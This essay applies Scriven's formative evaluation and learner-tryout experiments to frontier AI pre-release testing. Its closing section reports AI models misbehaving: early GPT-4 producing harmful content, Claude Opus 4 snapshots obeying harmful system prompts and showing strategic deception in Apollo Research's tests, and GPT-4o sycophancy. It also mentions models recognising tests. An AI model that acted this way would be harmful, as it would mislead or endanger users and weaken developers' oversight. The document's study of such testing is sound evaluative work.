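# Scriven's formative evaluation and the pre-release testing of frontier AI models: does trying a model out with users change what gets fixed?

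## What Scriven argued, and what would count as an answer for AI models

Formative evaluation means evaluating a product during its development in order to improve it. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the term in 1967, in a chapter on evaluating school curricula. He paired it with summative evaluation, which means evaluating a finished version so that others can decide whether to adopt, buy, allow or release it. Both terms are now used in many fields besides education. A common kind of formative evaluation is the tryout, in which people like the intended users try a draft product and the results go to the people who revise it. A tryout may end with a debriefing, in which someone asks the participants what they did, understood and found difficult.

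Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers do a great deal of pre-deployment testing, meaning any testing before they offer a model to its intended users, and much of it involves no ordinary users. A developer can set a model thousands of exam questions, pay specialists to attack it and count how often it refuses dangerous requests, and still not know what happens when a tired parent asks it about a child's fever. Do trials with users lead developers to fix faults they would otherwise have left? The old argument about school curricula is a good place to start, partly because each side underrated a point the other made.

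### Cronbach, Scriven and the unfinished course

During the 1960s the United States spent millions of dollars on new textbooks and approaches to teaching. Evaluators typically waited until a new course came out, then compared its students with students taking the old one. Some of the results were ambiguous, but many students taking the new courses had clearly learned very little, and the books were already in print by the time evaluators found this out.

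In 1963 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach published "Course Improvement Through Evaluation", which defined evaluation broadly as "the collection and use of information to make decisions about an ..." (quoted in Phillips, 2018, *The Many Functions of Evaluation in Education*). Cronbach sorted those decisions into three groups: how to improve a course, what to do with individual pupils, and how to regulate schools and teachers. The essay dealt with the first. Its best-known claim is that evaluation does more for education when it improves a course "while it is still fluid" than when it appraises a product already on the market (quoted in Clinton and Hattie, 2024, *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*). Cronbach was therefore arguing for formative evaluation four years before it had that name, which Phillips finds ironic.

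Scriven accepted the practice but objected to the ranking. In *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972), the shortened German translation of his 1967 chapter, he first separated the goals of evaluation from its roles. The goals hardly vary. An evaluator wants to know how well a thing performs, whether it beats the alternatives and whether it justifies its cost, and the method is basically the same for a coffee machine, a house plan or a curriculum. The roles vary a lot, because people use the answers for different purposes. Someone improving a civics course might ask whether it really gets across the difference between prejudice and political conviction, or whether it takes up too much class time. In this formative role, the answers stay inside the organisation writing the course. A school official deciding whether the finished course is worth its price also needs answers, and in this summative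 role they have to leave the organisation.

Scriven's main complaint was that talk of helpful, constructive evaluation had come to be used to calm nervous teachers, and that it let everyone forget that evaluation also has to judge whether something is any good. His counterexample to Cronbach was a set of primary school readers from the late 1950s that were successful but racist. It took a negative summative evaluation to get them out of the schools. A publisher content with its sales had little reason to look for that fault, and a formative evaluation done inside the publishing house could easily have left it uncorrected.

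Phillips recalls a good example for Cronbach's side too. Officials visited Stanford from a developing country that had built television towers and viewing stations to bring literacy programmes to remote villages. They wanted help with a summative evaluation. Cronbach asked whether the government, after years of effort and vast expense, would close the programme if it worked badly. The officials said of course not and, when asked why they wanted the evaluation, answered that it was expected. Phillips and the others spent the rest of the visit explaining that a study aimed at improving the broadcasts would be a better use of scarce money.

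The two stories conflict less than the two men did. Schools could still drop the readers, so a verdict could affect their decision. Nobody was going to switch off the television towers, so only a list of improvements could be useful. Which role of evaluation does more good depends on which decision is still open, and Scriven said as much when he advised projects to attempt both.

Cronbach and Scriven had a deeper disagreement about whether evaluators should pass judgement at all. Cronbach thought that in a democracy an unelected evaluator should not judge the value of a public programme, and should instead inform the groups with a stake in it. Scriven thought this was avoiding the evaluator's job. The disagreement matters less for what gets fixed, since a developer can use a fault report without accepting anybody's overall verdict. But it still matters when the developer is reluctant to call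 something a fault.

### What Scriven did not invent

Scriven introduced formative evaluation in a passage answering Cronbach, where he presented school trials as something that sensible developers already do. Anyone even slightly aware of the limits of their own judgement about their own work, he wrote, will test a curriculum in schools while still developing it. Developers use the feedback to revise the curriculum, and this familiar procedure is formative evaluation. The running comments of teachers and colleagues also count. People were evaluating instruction during its development well before 1967, when Scriven named the practice and gave it a place in a theory. According to Wikipedia's article on instructional design, he analysed the failure of training material and then suggested trying materials out with learners before declaring them final, but the passage that introduces formative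 evaluation contains no such analysis.

The Wikipedia version probably grew out of the disappointing textbooks, which were certainly in the background. The correction still matters because that version makes tryouts sound like a remedy derived from evidence about failures. In this passage, Scriven argues for them from a general observation that authors judge their own work badly. That is plausible, and it applies to AI companies as well as to textbook writers, but it doesn't show that tryouts produce better products. Showing that requires data, such as experiments comparing revised lessons with the originals.

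Scriven did add a strict idea of what a formative evaluation has to look at. In the English original, which Clinton and Hattie quote, it is "simply outcome evaluation of an intermediate stage" in the development of a teaching instrument. Scriven explained "outcome" with the example of an axe. An evaluator can examine the blade, weight distribution, steel and handle (intrinsic evaluation), or give the axe to a good woodcutter and look at the cuts (outcome evaluation). For a curriculum, the outcomes are the effects on students. Either approach can serve either role, and Scriven favoured a mixture, since some qualities of a course, such as its elegance or how up to date it is, do not appear in test scores.

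He also saw several ways a school trial could mislead. A class average can hide pupils who got worse. Developers may credit their materials with a success that came from one teacher's skill or enthusiasm, so other teachers need to try the materials too. A small gain in understanding may matter a great deal in the long run but not show up on any test.

Scriven also considered who should do the evaluating. He warned that professional evaluators can be so critical that they endanger a productive team, or can waste its time by demanding goals in measurable form. If they come to share the team's goals, they lose their independence. His solution was to keep formative and summative evaluators apart as far as possible. Formative evaluators work with the team and may help to plan the summative study, but different people carry it out. In his 2012 note *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*,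 Scriven was still worried about "co-authorship bias", presumably the bias of an evaluator whose own suggestions have become part of the product. An AI company has the same problem if its safety team both advises on training and approves the release.

### Formative does not mean gentle

By around 1990 Scriven thought that the formative side had become too dominant, and he published a list of fallacies about the two terms. Clinton and Hattie review the list and add some fallacies of their own. The first is to treat formative and summative as different types of evaluation, when the difference lies in the purpose. The usual illustration comes from another evaluator, Bob Stake, who said that when the cook tastes the soup, that is formative, and when the guests taste it, that is summative. This is slightly unhelpful because it leaves out the tryout. If the cook gives a guest a spoonful while there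 is still time to add salt, the evaluation is formative even though the guest does the tasting.

Scriven also considered it a fallacy that formative work can be more casual, because sloppy measurement in the middle of development sends the corrections the wrong way. Cronbach's group at least partly disagreed, holding that formative studies are often smaller, quicker and less formal, and that less rigorous designs have their uses. Each position can be right, depending on the fault. Five confused users are enough to show that a button is in the wrong place, but finding harmful advice that a model gives once in ten thousand conversations takes a far larger test.

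Scriven also insisted that a formative evaluator owes the developers an overall judgement as well as a list of defects. In 1993 he wrote that good formative evaluation serves partly as an "early-warning summative", in which somebody tells the project staff partway through how the finished product is likely to fare with outsiders. He made the same point about evaluating teachers in the 2012 note, where he suspected that people prefer to comment on separate aspects because an overall grade feels like a criticism of the person. A tester of an AI model would fall short in the same way by reporting forty faults without saying that the model isn't fit to release.

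Scriven's five levels of formative evaluation also date from this later period. Clinton and Hattie set them out as follows:

- Level 0: the author or inventor improves the draft.
- Level 1: colleagues from outside the development group criticise it in-house.
- Level 2: the developers run field trials, with members of the team there to give support.
- Level 3: supposedly typical users work with it on their own, at remote sites and in their usual surroundings, without help. This is the classic beta test of the software industry.
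- Level 4: outside experts carry out a full-scale commissioned evaluation, with systematic experiments on end users.

Tryouts begin at level 2. The step up to level 3 is bigger than it looks, because a helpful team member sitting with the user will clear up the confusion that the trial should expose.

### Where AI testing sits on the five levels

A developer builds a frontier model by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer saves snapshots, which are versions of the model from partway through training, and testers often work on a snapshot because the release version does not exist yet. In one respect this matches Scriven's definition of formative evaluation exactly, because it evaluates an intermediate stage. However, the released model may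 differ from the snapshot in ways that nobody has tested.

The development team's own checks, including automatic scoring on sets of questions, belong at level 0. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave badly, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon. It is a level 1 critique when staff from another team do it. Red-teaming by outside specialists is as independent as level 4 requires, but it usually lacks the experiments with end users that level 4 also requires.

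Most red-teaming therefore resembles expert review more than a learner tryout, and instructional designers have long kept those two apart. *Formative Evaluation*, a teaching page at George Mason University, lists several standard models of the process. Tessmer's model starts with expert review, followed by one-on-one evaluation, small-group evaluation and a field test. Smith and Ragan's model also lists expert reviews separately from "learner validation". A mathematician reviewing a maths textbook will catch a wrong proof, but designers need to try the book with twelve-year-olds to find the page where the children give up.

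A red-teamer is in the mathematician's position. He or she knows roughly what a bad answer looks like, distrusts everything the model produces and is trying to break it. An ordinary user may believe a confident wrong answer, or phrase a medical question so vaguely that the model guesses, and a red-teamer would have to imitate that behavior. Red-teamers also mostly judge the text that comes out. Since the text is the product, this is closer to inspecting the axe than to looking at its cuts. Some of a model's real users are attackers, and a skilled red-teamer is fairly typical of them. Red-teaming therefore works as a tryout for misuse, but it is a poor substitute for a tryout with other users.

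An A/B test is a live comparison in which a random share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. The setting matches level 3, since real users work at home without help. Random assignment adds some of the rigour of level 4, but the developer runs the test and picks the measures. Users may not know they are in a trial, and the developer generally learns what they clicked and typed but doesn't hear from them what they understood. A fault that users like can also pass an A/B test, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

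Staged release means releasing a model to successively larger groups, or releasing successively stronger versions, with a chance to stop or revise in between. A first stage with a few selected partners, in close contact with the developer, is roughly level 2, and a wider preview is level 3. These classifications hold only if the developer has a real chance to revise the model between stages. An early stage is simply an early launch if the date of the next one is fixed regardless of what users report.

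A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. It has no level of its own because it describes tests and is not itself a test. It is summative by Scriven's criterion of who receives the results, since it goes to outsiders who have to decide whether to trust or use the model. Some of the work it describes was formative, though, and the card is often the only public record of that work. Because the developer also sells the model, its account may not be impartial.

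### A test in four parts

It is easy to find developers who tried a product out, learned something and changed something. That sequence alone proves little. A tryout changes what gets fixed only if all four of the following hold:

1. The tryout reveals a fault.
2. Other methods would have missed that fault.
3. The developer acts on it.
4. The revision removes it.

Faults may be harder to reveal in a model than in a lesson, for two reasons that people sometimes give for rejecting the comparison altogether. First, a printed page is the same in a trial as in a classroom, whereas a model's behaviour changes with its context. It may even change because of test recognition, a model's ability to tell, or its belief, that it is being tested and not used. Second, a developer cannot interview hundreds of millions of users. Evidence can settle how much each reason matters, but the second already looks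 overstated, since a tryout needs only a sample of users and a company can interview forty people.

Developers' own accounts most often leave out whether other methods would have missed the fault. Suppose users in a trial notice that a model invents legal citations. If the company's automatic checks would have caught the same fault a week later, the trial saved a week. Crediting the trial with more requires a comparison. One option is to test the same model both with users and with automatic checks, and list separately what each method found. A better one is to have two revisers work from the same draft, with only one seeing the users' results. Without such a comparison, a dated record of who found the fault and which earlier tests the model had passed still has some value.

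Acting on the fault is a separate step. Clinton and Hattie consider it a fallacy that formative evaluation must lead to improvement, since evaluators do not control what happens to their findings. They mention cases where nobody has an opportunity to follow up, or where the recipients do not understand the findings. Scriven himself suggested that a project leader might pass on only the serious criticisms at first and hold back the rest until a major revision. That is humane, but the criticisms held back could easily be lost. In an AI company, acting could mean retraining the model, changing its standing instructions, adding a filter, or postponing the release. Releasing the model with the fault described in a system card may be honest, but it leaves the fault in place.

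Revisions also don't always work. Rewriting a muddled paragraph leaves the rest of a book as it was, but retraining a model to stop one behaviour may change something else, and the behaviour may still appear when a request is worded differently. Evidence that a revision worked therefore has to come from a fresh test of the revised version, preferably with people who took no part in the first trial, and that test should also check for new faults.

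Phillips offers the children's television programme *Sesame Street* as a classic case of formative evaluation, and it helps show how demanding the four parts are. Its makers built each hour-long show from short, replaceable scenes and ran quick, informal studies with small numbers of children, getting answers within hours or days. They wanted to know how long a scene should last, how many letters and numbers one show could teach, and how many characters children could follow on screen at once. The studies also showed that children paid more attention and learned more when an adult merely watched alongside them, so the makers added jokes and satire for adults. The trials therefore revealed a weakness, the makers had not expected it, and they acted on it. On the last part, Phillips reports that one of the puppets was as popular with adults as with children, but does not compare what children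 learned before and after the jokes were added.

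## Experiments on trying out and revising teaching materials

The *Sesame Street* story doesn't include a comparison of what children learned before and after a change. Instructional designers have made such comparisons many times. From the early 1960s, they tried out draft lessons on learners, revised the lessons, and gave the draft and the revision to new learners to see which taught more. Most of the lessons were short and most of the studies were small. But lessons make good test cases because the author can usually say what a learner should know by the end, and a test can then show whether a revision helped.

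### How a tryout runs

Weston's *Formative Evaluation of Instructional Materials* describes three stages of testing with learners. In the first, one learner works through the draft with the developer alongside. The learner should question and criticise everything, including the wording of the test. Wherever the learner gets stuck, the developer explains, rephrases and gives extra examples, and records this help because anything the developer had to explain is probably missing from the lesson. Major faults, such as a poor teaching strategy or a muddled order of topics, usually turn up at this stage. One learner may have difficulties that others don't share, so the usual advice is to hold at least three sessions with different people.

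The developer then revises the draft and tries it with a group, for which recommended sizes range from four people to thirty. The learners take a pretest before the lesson and a posttest after it, and the difference estimates what the lesson taught them. The answers to individual questions are more useful for revising the lesson. If most of the group already knew something, the lesson can spend less time on it. If many still get a question wrong afterwards, either the lesson failed at that point or the question is a bad one, and the developer can try to find out which in a debriefing.

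After another revision, learners use the nearly finished materials in a field test, under conditions as close as possible to normal use. This reveals different kinds of faults. In Weston's example, the instructions for a chemistry experiment are perfectly clear, but nobody has thought about where the equipment is.

### Abedor's debriefing

One practical difficulty is how much the developer should talk. Susan Markle, a specialist in self-teaching texts, pointed out in 1967 that talking with the student throughout makes the final test result suspect, because the student has been tutored, but that a tester who speaks only when the student falters will miss remarks that begin "I know what you want here, but". Abedor (1971), in *Development and Validation of a Model Explicating the Formative Evaluation Process*, quotes Markle on this problem and describes a procedure that leaves most of the talking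 until after the test.

Abedor worked at Michigan State University on lessons that students took alone in a booth, with slides, an audio tape and a workbook. His first plan had three stages: a technical review, individual tutoring sessions and a large trial. Seven faculty members who had made such lessons found the plan far too complex and time-consuming, so he replaced most of it with a single session.

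Nine to twelve volunteers of mixed ability each worked through the lesson, with its author there to answer questions. They then took a posttest and filled in an attitude survey. During a 15-minute break, the organisers scored both and listed every item that had troubled at least 30% of the group. The author then led a debriefing with that list as the agenda. Students could also raise other problems, and the author encouraged them to suggest solutions.

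The threshold keeps the meeting short and prevents costly changes based on one student's odd difficulty. But in a group of twelve, at least four people must have trouble with the same item to put it on the agenda. A fault that affects one learner in twenty would almost never get there, though a student might still bring it up. If a third of the group has trouble with an item even with the author there to help, the problem is almost certainly real.

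In the autumn of 1970 three faculty members tried the procedure on five lessons. After the first tryout, the faculty members judged two of the drafts good enough to leave unchanged and revised the other three. Abedor then randomly assigned new volunteers to the draft or the revised version of these three lessons and compared the groups on posttest score, gain from pretest to posttest, the share of students reaching a set standard, and attitude to the lesson. For two lessons the revised version did significantly better on all four measures. For the third it did significantly better only on posttest score.

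Abedor counted this as success on nine measures out of twelve. That count is slightly generous, since three of the four measures come largely from the same test, but the basic result is solid because the versions were assigned at random. He admitted that he could not separate the effect of the procedure from the contributions of the people using it. He was one of those people, since he inspected the drafts and helped the authors apply his method.

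### Do revised lessons teach more than drafts?

Other researchers got much the same result with different lessons and different revisers. *A Comparison of the Effectiveness, Cost and Efficiency of Four Formative Evaluation Conditions* (Bordonaro, 1993) summarises one such experiment, from *Generalizability of rules for empirical revision* (Baker, 1970). Ten graduate students of instructional design each wrote a lesson for fifth-grade pupils on a topic of their choice. After a tryout, Baker randomly redistributed the lessons and their test scores among the ten students for revision. A different group of fifth-graders then took the revised lessons, and posttest scores improved significantly.

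In 1976, Kandaswamy, Stolovitch and Thiagarajan had four teachers revise an eighth-grade mathematics lesson using pupils' test results. Pupils learned more from the revised versions than from the draft, and it made no significant difference whether the results came from one-to-one sessions or from a group. Wager found the same thing in 1983 with a ninth-grade mathematics lesson and four graduate students as revisers. Wager also noticed that strong pupils tended to point out broad inaccuracies in the content, while weaker pupils had trouble with things like vocabulary. Revisions based on a mixture of pupils led to higher scores than revisions based on either kind alone, which is a good reason not to recruit only enthusiasts for a tryout.

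Some revisions were based on very few learners. Abedor describes a 1965 study in which Robeck revised a short self-teaching text on English money after watching one bright sixth-grader use it, then revised it again after watching a second child. When larger groups used the texts, both revisions did better than the draft, but the second was not significantly better than the first. One child was apparently enough to reveal the worst faults, perhaps because nearly every child would run into them.

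Silberman and Coulson went furthest towards showing why revised lessons work. In experiments reported in 1965, a tutor sat with one child at a time and helped whenever the child made an error, looked puzzled or asked a question. If several children needed similar help, the researchers added it to the lesson. They improved four programmes this way, in reading, arithmetic, Spanish and geometry, then looked for patterns in their changes and arrived at three rules. A lesson should contain the information needed for every test question, leave out material unrelated to the test, and not let a pupil move on before mastering the current topic.

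They then took these improvements out of effective lessons and gave the damaged versions to new pupils, who did worse. This is stronger evidence than comparing a draft with its revision, because it ties the gain to particular changes. It also shows that tryouts can teach developers something they can use in the next lesson. The first two rules, though, partly fit a lesson to its test, and a pupil taught exactly what the test asks will score well on it whatever else he or she has understood.

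Revision also sometimes failed. In the mid-1960s VanderMeer tested a film and a filmstrip, each on more than 200 schoolchildren. He revised the passages that matched the test questions children most often got wrong, for example by adding arrows to the picture or simplifying the narration. Some of the changes worked, but overall the revised versions were no better. After a second round of revision, scores improved on about a third of the relevant questions for the film and half for the filmstrip.

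VanderMeer's team did not watch or interview any of the children. Abedor concluded that test errors can show where a lesson goes wrong without showing how to fix it. That is a reasonable reading, but VanderMeer did not repeat the study with interviews, so we can only guess that talking to the children would have led to better revisions.

Revising a lesson after a tryout usually improves it. The last of the four parts of the test for a useful tryout, that the revision removes the fault, is therefore achievable in teaching. But these experiments changed two things at once. The revised lesson benefited both from learners' results and from someone working on it again.

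### What if the reviser never sees the learners' results?

Abedor repeats the educational researcher A. A. Lumsdaine's complaint that there was little research showing that revision based on tests produced better learning than skilled editing. The comparison matters because an editor can see that a paragraph is muddled without trying it out on students.

In 1968, Rosen had one group of instructional designers revise a text using students' test scores and another revise it using their own judgement. Students who read either revision did better on a test than those who read the original, but later accounts differ on how the two revisions compared. Saroyan-Farivar (1989) reports in *The Review Process in Formative Evaluation of Instructional Text* that the version based on students' scores was more effective. Weston mentions no such difference and cites Rosen as evidence that any kind of formative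 evaluation helps, with or without students.

Saroyan-Farivar's account is more specific and probably more reliable, since a summary can easily leave out a result. Neither writer gives the size of the difference, but both report the awkward result that designers improved the lesson without seeing any students' answers.

Golas repeated the comparison in the early 1980s with a US Army training lesson. One set of revisers had learners' test data, and the other had editing guidelines that experts had based on their knowledge of effective teaching. Golas randomly assigned 70 soldiers to the two revised versions, and their average scores did not differ significantly. The guidelines cost less, so Golas recommended them. In 1983, Dupont and Stolovitch compared revisions based on learners' data with revisions based on experts' comments. They tested 90 college students on what they remembered and again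 found no significant difference.

These results are weaker than they sound, in both directions. Bordonaro points out that neither study reported how the original draft performed. Without that, two revisions that come out equal may both have helped, or neither may have. Golas also had only about 35 soldiers in each group, so the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). It could easily have missed a modest benefit from learners' data.

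There is better evidence that editing alone can work. Montague, Ellis and Wulfeck revised the part of a US Navy course for radio operators that covered types of call sign, using a checklist devised by experts and no data from learners. Students who studied the revised version scored higher than those who studied the original.

### One article, four revisions

Bordonaro aimed to make all these comparisons in one experiment. The material was a six-page article on diet and cancer that chemistry professors at McGill University had written for non-science students. Earlier studies in the same research programme had collected comments and test results from students, and reviews from experts. Instructional designers had then produced four revised versions, one using the students' data, one using the experts' reviews, one using both and one using neither.

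Each undergraduate received a version at random. A fifth group got the unrevised draft, and a sixth took the test without reading anything. The test had 13 true-or-false and 17 multiple-choice questions, which students answered without looking back at the article. They also marked how confident they were in each answer, and Bordonaro used these ratings to calculate a second score that penalized confident mistakes. The results below cover the 187 students who remained after he discarded 11 spoiled papers.

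| Version | Students | Mean score out of 30 | Standard deviation | Mean confidence-weighted score (−120 to 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 30 | 15.70 | 2.89 | 7.77 |
| Draft | 31 | 19.32 | 3.64 | 30.13 |
| Revised without data | 31 | 20.97 | 3.51 | 40.39 |
| Revised with experts' data | 34 | 20.65 | 3.95 | 40.32 |
| Revised with learners' data | 31 | 21.32 | 3.02 | 44.90 |
| Revised with both | 30 | 21.47 | 3.23 | 48.23 |

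People who read the draft scored about 3.6 points higher than people who read nothing. The version revised with learners' data raised scores by another 2.00 points, a large gain compared with what the draft itself taught. But revisions by designers who had no data raised scores by 1.65 points. Learners' data accounts for the other 0.35 of a point, and experts' data seems to have added nothing.

Bordonaro read the results differently. In a statistical test designed for comparing several groups with one baseline, only the two versions using learners' data were significantly better than the draft. He concluded that only learners' data had improved the article, and that learners must have been better at detecting its problems.

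The conclusion doesn't follow. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a version had to beat the draft by about 1.9 points for the difference to be significant. The version with learners' data beat it by 2.00 points and the version without data by 1.65. Those two versions were only 0.35 points apart, and the fact that one reached significance and the other didn't doesn't show that one was better than the other. Finding out whether learners' data made a difference requires comparing those two versions with each other.

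With 31 students in each group, the difference of 0.35 has a standard error of √(3.51²/31 + 3.02²/31), or about 0.83. The standard error measures how far a difference between two averages is likely to stray by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the difference, from about −1.3 to 2.0. Learners' data might therefore have made the article worse by more than a point, or more than doubled the benefit of revising. An experiment would need roughly 1,400 students in each group to detect a true difference of 0.35 reliably.

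The gain of 1.65 points without data is uncertain too, with an interval from about −0.2 to 3.5. The confidence-weighted scores show a similar pattern, although they seem to favor learners' data slightly more. On that measure, the version revised with learners' data gained 14.8 points over the draft. Revision without any data accounted for 10.3 of those points, and the interval for the remaining 4.5 runs from about −5 to 14. Bordonaro also compared the four revised versions directly and found no significant differences among them on either measure. He reported this result clearly but still recommended collecting data from learners.

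The experiment also compared only four texts, because all the students given a particular version read the same text. If one designer wrote better than another, the difference would look like an effect of the data, however many students took part. Bordonaro describes the designers as demographically similar, but does not say how many worked on each version. A fairer trial would have had perhaps ten designers revise the article with data and ten without, and compared the twenty texts. Length may also matter. The draft takes up 7 pages of the thesis's appendices and the revised versions 16 to 19. Layout may explain some of the difference, but readers of a longer article may have spent more time on the subject.

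Cost further weakens the case for tryouts. Eight professional revisers estimated the cost of revising an article like this one. Their estimates averaged a little under $600 without data, between $800 and $1,000 with either learners' or experts' data, and $1,300 with both. Bordonaro recommended using learners' data because it was the cheapest option that significantly improved on the draft. A client who looked at the averages might reasonably have decided not to spend the extra few hundred dollars. Publishers mostly didn't pay for any of these procedures. Saroyan-Farivar cites surveys from the 1970s, in the United States and Quebec, which found that only about 1% of school materials had gone through formative evaluation.

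If an AI company tries a model out with users, revises it for two months and ends up with a better one, its own staff might have improved the model nearly as much without the users. Baker and Wager face the same doubt.

### What learners see and experts miss

Learners and experts notice different things. Israeloff compared their comments on the diet and cancer article in an earlier study in the McGill programme. Experts identified more problems, but learners described the problems they found in more detail. Bordonaro suggested that this detail helps a reviser understand what is wrong and so fix it. That seems likely, but his test scores are too imprecise to confirm it.

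Critics of expert review also argue that experts overlook things that confuse learners and complain about things that don't. Weston cites a 1963 study by Rothkopf in which students tended to learn less from the teaching materials that experts ranked more highly.

Rothkopf's finding suggests that experts cannot be trusted to predict how well a lesson will teach, so their approval is a poor substitute for a trial. They may still be useful for finding faults. Someone could misjudge which of two textbooks will work better in class and still spot a wrong date in one of them.

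The opposite mistake is to rely only on learners. Weston's *The Importance of Involving Experts and Learners in Formative Evaluation* describes the evaluation of a filmstrip on world hunger made for Canadian high schools. Two professors of agriculture noticed a wrong figure for the number of hungry people, which turned out to be a typing error. They also objected that the filmstrip gave a biased picture of people in developing countries and repeated the myth that hunger exists because there isn't enough food. Three specialists in instructional design were more worried that the filmstrip never stated its objectives.

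Weston's team also showed the filmstrip to 168 pupils, who could report whether it was boring, whether the tape went too fast and whether they knew what they were supposed to be learning. The professors could only guess at those things. But a pupil who has just learned from a filmstrip that the world is short of food can't be expected to point out that the claim is false. A posttest might even make matters worse, since a pupil who absorbed the false claim would be marked correct.

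Trying out a product that gives people information is a good way to find out whether users are confused, bored or unable to do what the product asks of them. It is much less likely to show that they have been misled, unless somebody who knows the right answers checks what they came away believing. In the experiments on lessons, the lesson's author usually supplied those answers in advance by writing the test. Users of an AI model ask their own questions, so someone has to do the checking afterwards.

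### What revisers do with the results

When learners' results make little difference to the revised lesson, the reviser may have been able to find the same faults without them, or may not have used them.

In 1968, Dick gave four inexperienced writers a self-teaching calculus text to revise, along with seven kinds of information from 85 students and seven rules for combining it. The information included the students' test answers, error rates and comments, and their teachers' comments. Abedor reports that the writers ignored most of what they were given. They looked mainly at error rates and, where those seemed too high, at the teachers' comments. None of them applied the rules in the order suggested. Asked what they would prefer, they chose statistics from 40 or 50 students over going through the text with three or four in person. Their choice is understandable, since large samples look more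 trustworthy and are easier to arrange, but the same sort of evidence had left VanderMeer's team guessing.

Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a later experiment, eight experienced instructional designers each revised two printed modules and thought aloud as they worked. They were significantly more likely to draw on their own knowledge than to use the feedback they were given. When they did use feedback, they preferred learners' comments to other kinds. They also believed they had used the feedback more than the recordings showed.

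That last finding suggests that developers' own accounts of what a trial changed are weaker evidence than they seem, even when the developers are sincere. These designers had no obvious reason to exaggerate and were describing work they had only just done. The recordings are imperfect too, since an experienced designer may respond to feedback so automatically that he or she never mentions it, but the finding is still a reason for caution.

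Revisers also differ a lot. Saroyan-Farivar asked three subject experts and three instructional designers to revise the same unit on microbiology while thinking aloud. A closer look at their comments showed that much of what they did was personal habit, although people with the same training had at first seemed to work in similar ways. Kandaswamy had warned in 1980 that different revisers might make radically different changes from the same test results. This is why we can learn so little about the data from an experiment like Bordonaro's, which had only one revised text for each kind of data.

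This changes how to read the disappointing comparisons. Rosen, Golas and Bordonaro tested the effect of giving learners' results to a reviser. If the reviser works mostly from existing knowledge, the versions made with and without the results will be similar, however informative the results were. So the small difference in Bordonaro's study may reflect how the designers worked as much as how useful the learners' results were. It still describes what a developer can expect from collecting data and passing it on, as many organisations do.

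Abedor's procedure is interesting mainly because the author had to go through the list of things that had troubled the students with them in person, and could ask what they had misunderstood. An author can still overlook a complaint made in person, but less easily than one in a table of error rates, and students may be politer to an author's face. Authors in Abedor's trials could also decide that nothing needed changing, and did so for two of the five lessons. Nobody revised those two lessons, so we don't know whether the authors were right. None of these experiments compared an author who had met the learners with one who had seen only their scores. We would learn more about how to run a tryout from that comparison than from another test of a draft against its revision.

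## What developers' records say was changed before release

AI developers publish records of their testing in system cards, safety reports and occasional posts about a particular collaboration. They do not usually try out a draft model and its revision on randomly chosen users, as Abedor did with lessons, but the best records let a reader follow a fault from its discovery to a change in the model or its safeguards. The records show that testing before release gets some faults fixed. But nearly all the testers in them were specialists, and it is often hard to tell whether they found anything the developer didn't already know.

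### GPT-4, early and late

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. The experts tried early versions of the model, then versions with some of the safeguards, and OpenAI repeated the testing as it added more safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares answers from an early version of the model, which followed instructions but had few safeguards, with answers from the version it launched. When deliberately probed, the early version produced hate speech, encouragement to self-harm and material useful for planning violence. The launch version behaved much more safely in most cases. OpenAI had retrained it to refuse such requests, using material that included prompts written by red-teamers. Readers can therefore trace types of fault, but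 not individual faults, from the red-teamers to the changed answers.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is weaker than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged that it picked the examples by hand to illustrate particular problems. Its most striking figure, an 82% fall in the tendency to answer forbidden requests, compares GPT-4 with a different model, GPT-3.5. The differences between the two versions of GPT-4 also reflect all the safety work OpenAI did in between, much of which needed no outside experts. For example, most of the prompts for one important part of the refusal training came from users of OpenAI's existing products, with their consent.

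OpenAI acknowledged that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that many had advanced degrees. It thought its choice of people favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. According to the card, some early studies suggested that GPT-4's cautious phrasing might make people rely on it too much, because they come to trust a model that sounds careful. Finding this problem needed a different sort of tester, because nobody can see it by reading the answers. OpenAI urged companies building on GPT-4 to tell their users to check what it wrote, but the model still hedged at launch.

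### Claude Opus 4 and the missing dataset

A company that builds a product on a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that apply to every conversation. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that early snapshots obeyed these instructions far too readily. They would often help with drug dealing or an attack on infrastructure if the system prompt told them to. Anthropic called this the most concerning problem in its testing.

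While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. It was the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic put it back, but did not think the omission was the only cause, and made several other changes to its training. It then tested the model again, including with requests to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots had complied with these requests in almost every case, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

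That record is unusually complete, with a fault, a likely cause, a change and a new test. Anthropic started looking because of how the snapshots behaved, though someone could also have noticed the missing dataset by checking a list.

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, an outside group, to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot even inside the company. Fortune (2025) reported the advice when Claude Opus 4 came out, but Anthropic did not release the snapshot that Apollo had tested. Anthropic does not credit Apollo with discovering the missing dataset. It wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, and blamed most, though not all, of the bad behaviour on the same excessive obedience.

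If that account is right, Apollo confirmed a serious fault that Anthropic had found on its own. Anthropic gives no dates for its observations, so outsiders have to take its word for this.

Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed, from similar scenarios in its own automated tests, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well be true, and Apollo's tests had real weaknesses. Most told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and some used obviously invented company names. But Apollo had found a serious fault, so once Anthropic had revised the model, the natural next step was to ask Apollo to run the same tests again and compare the results.

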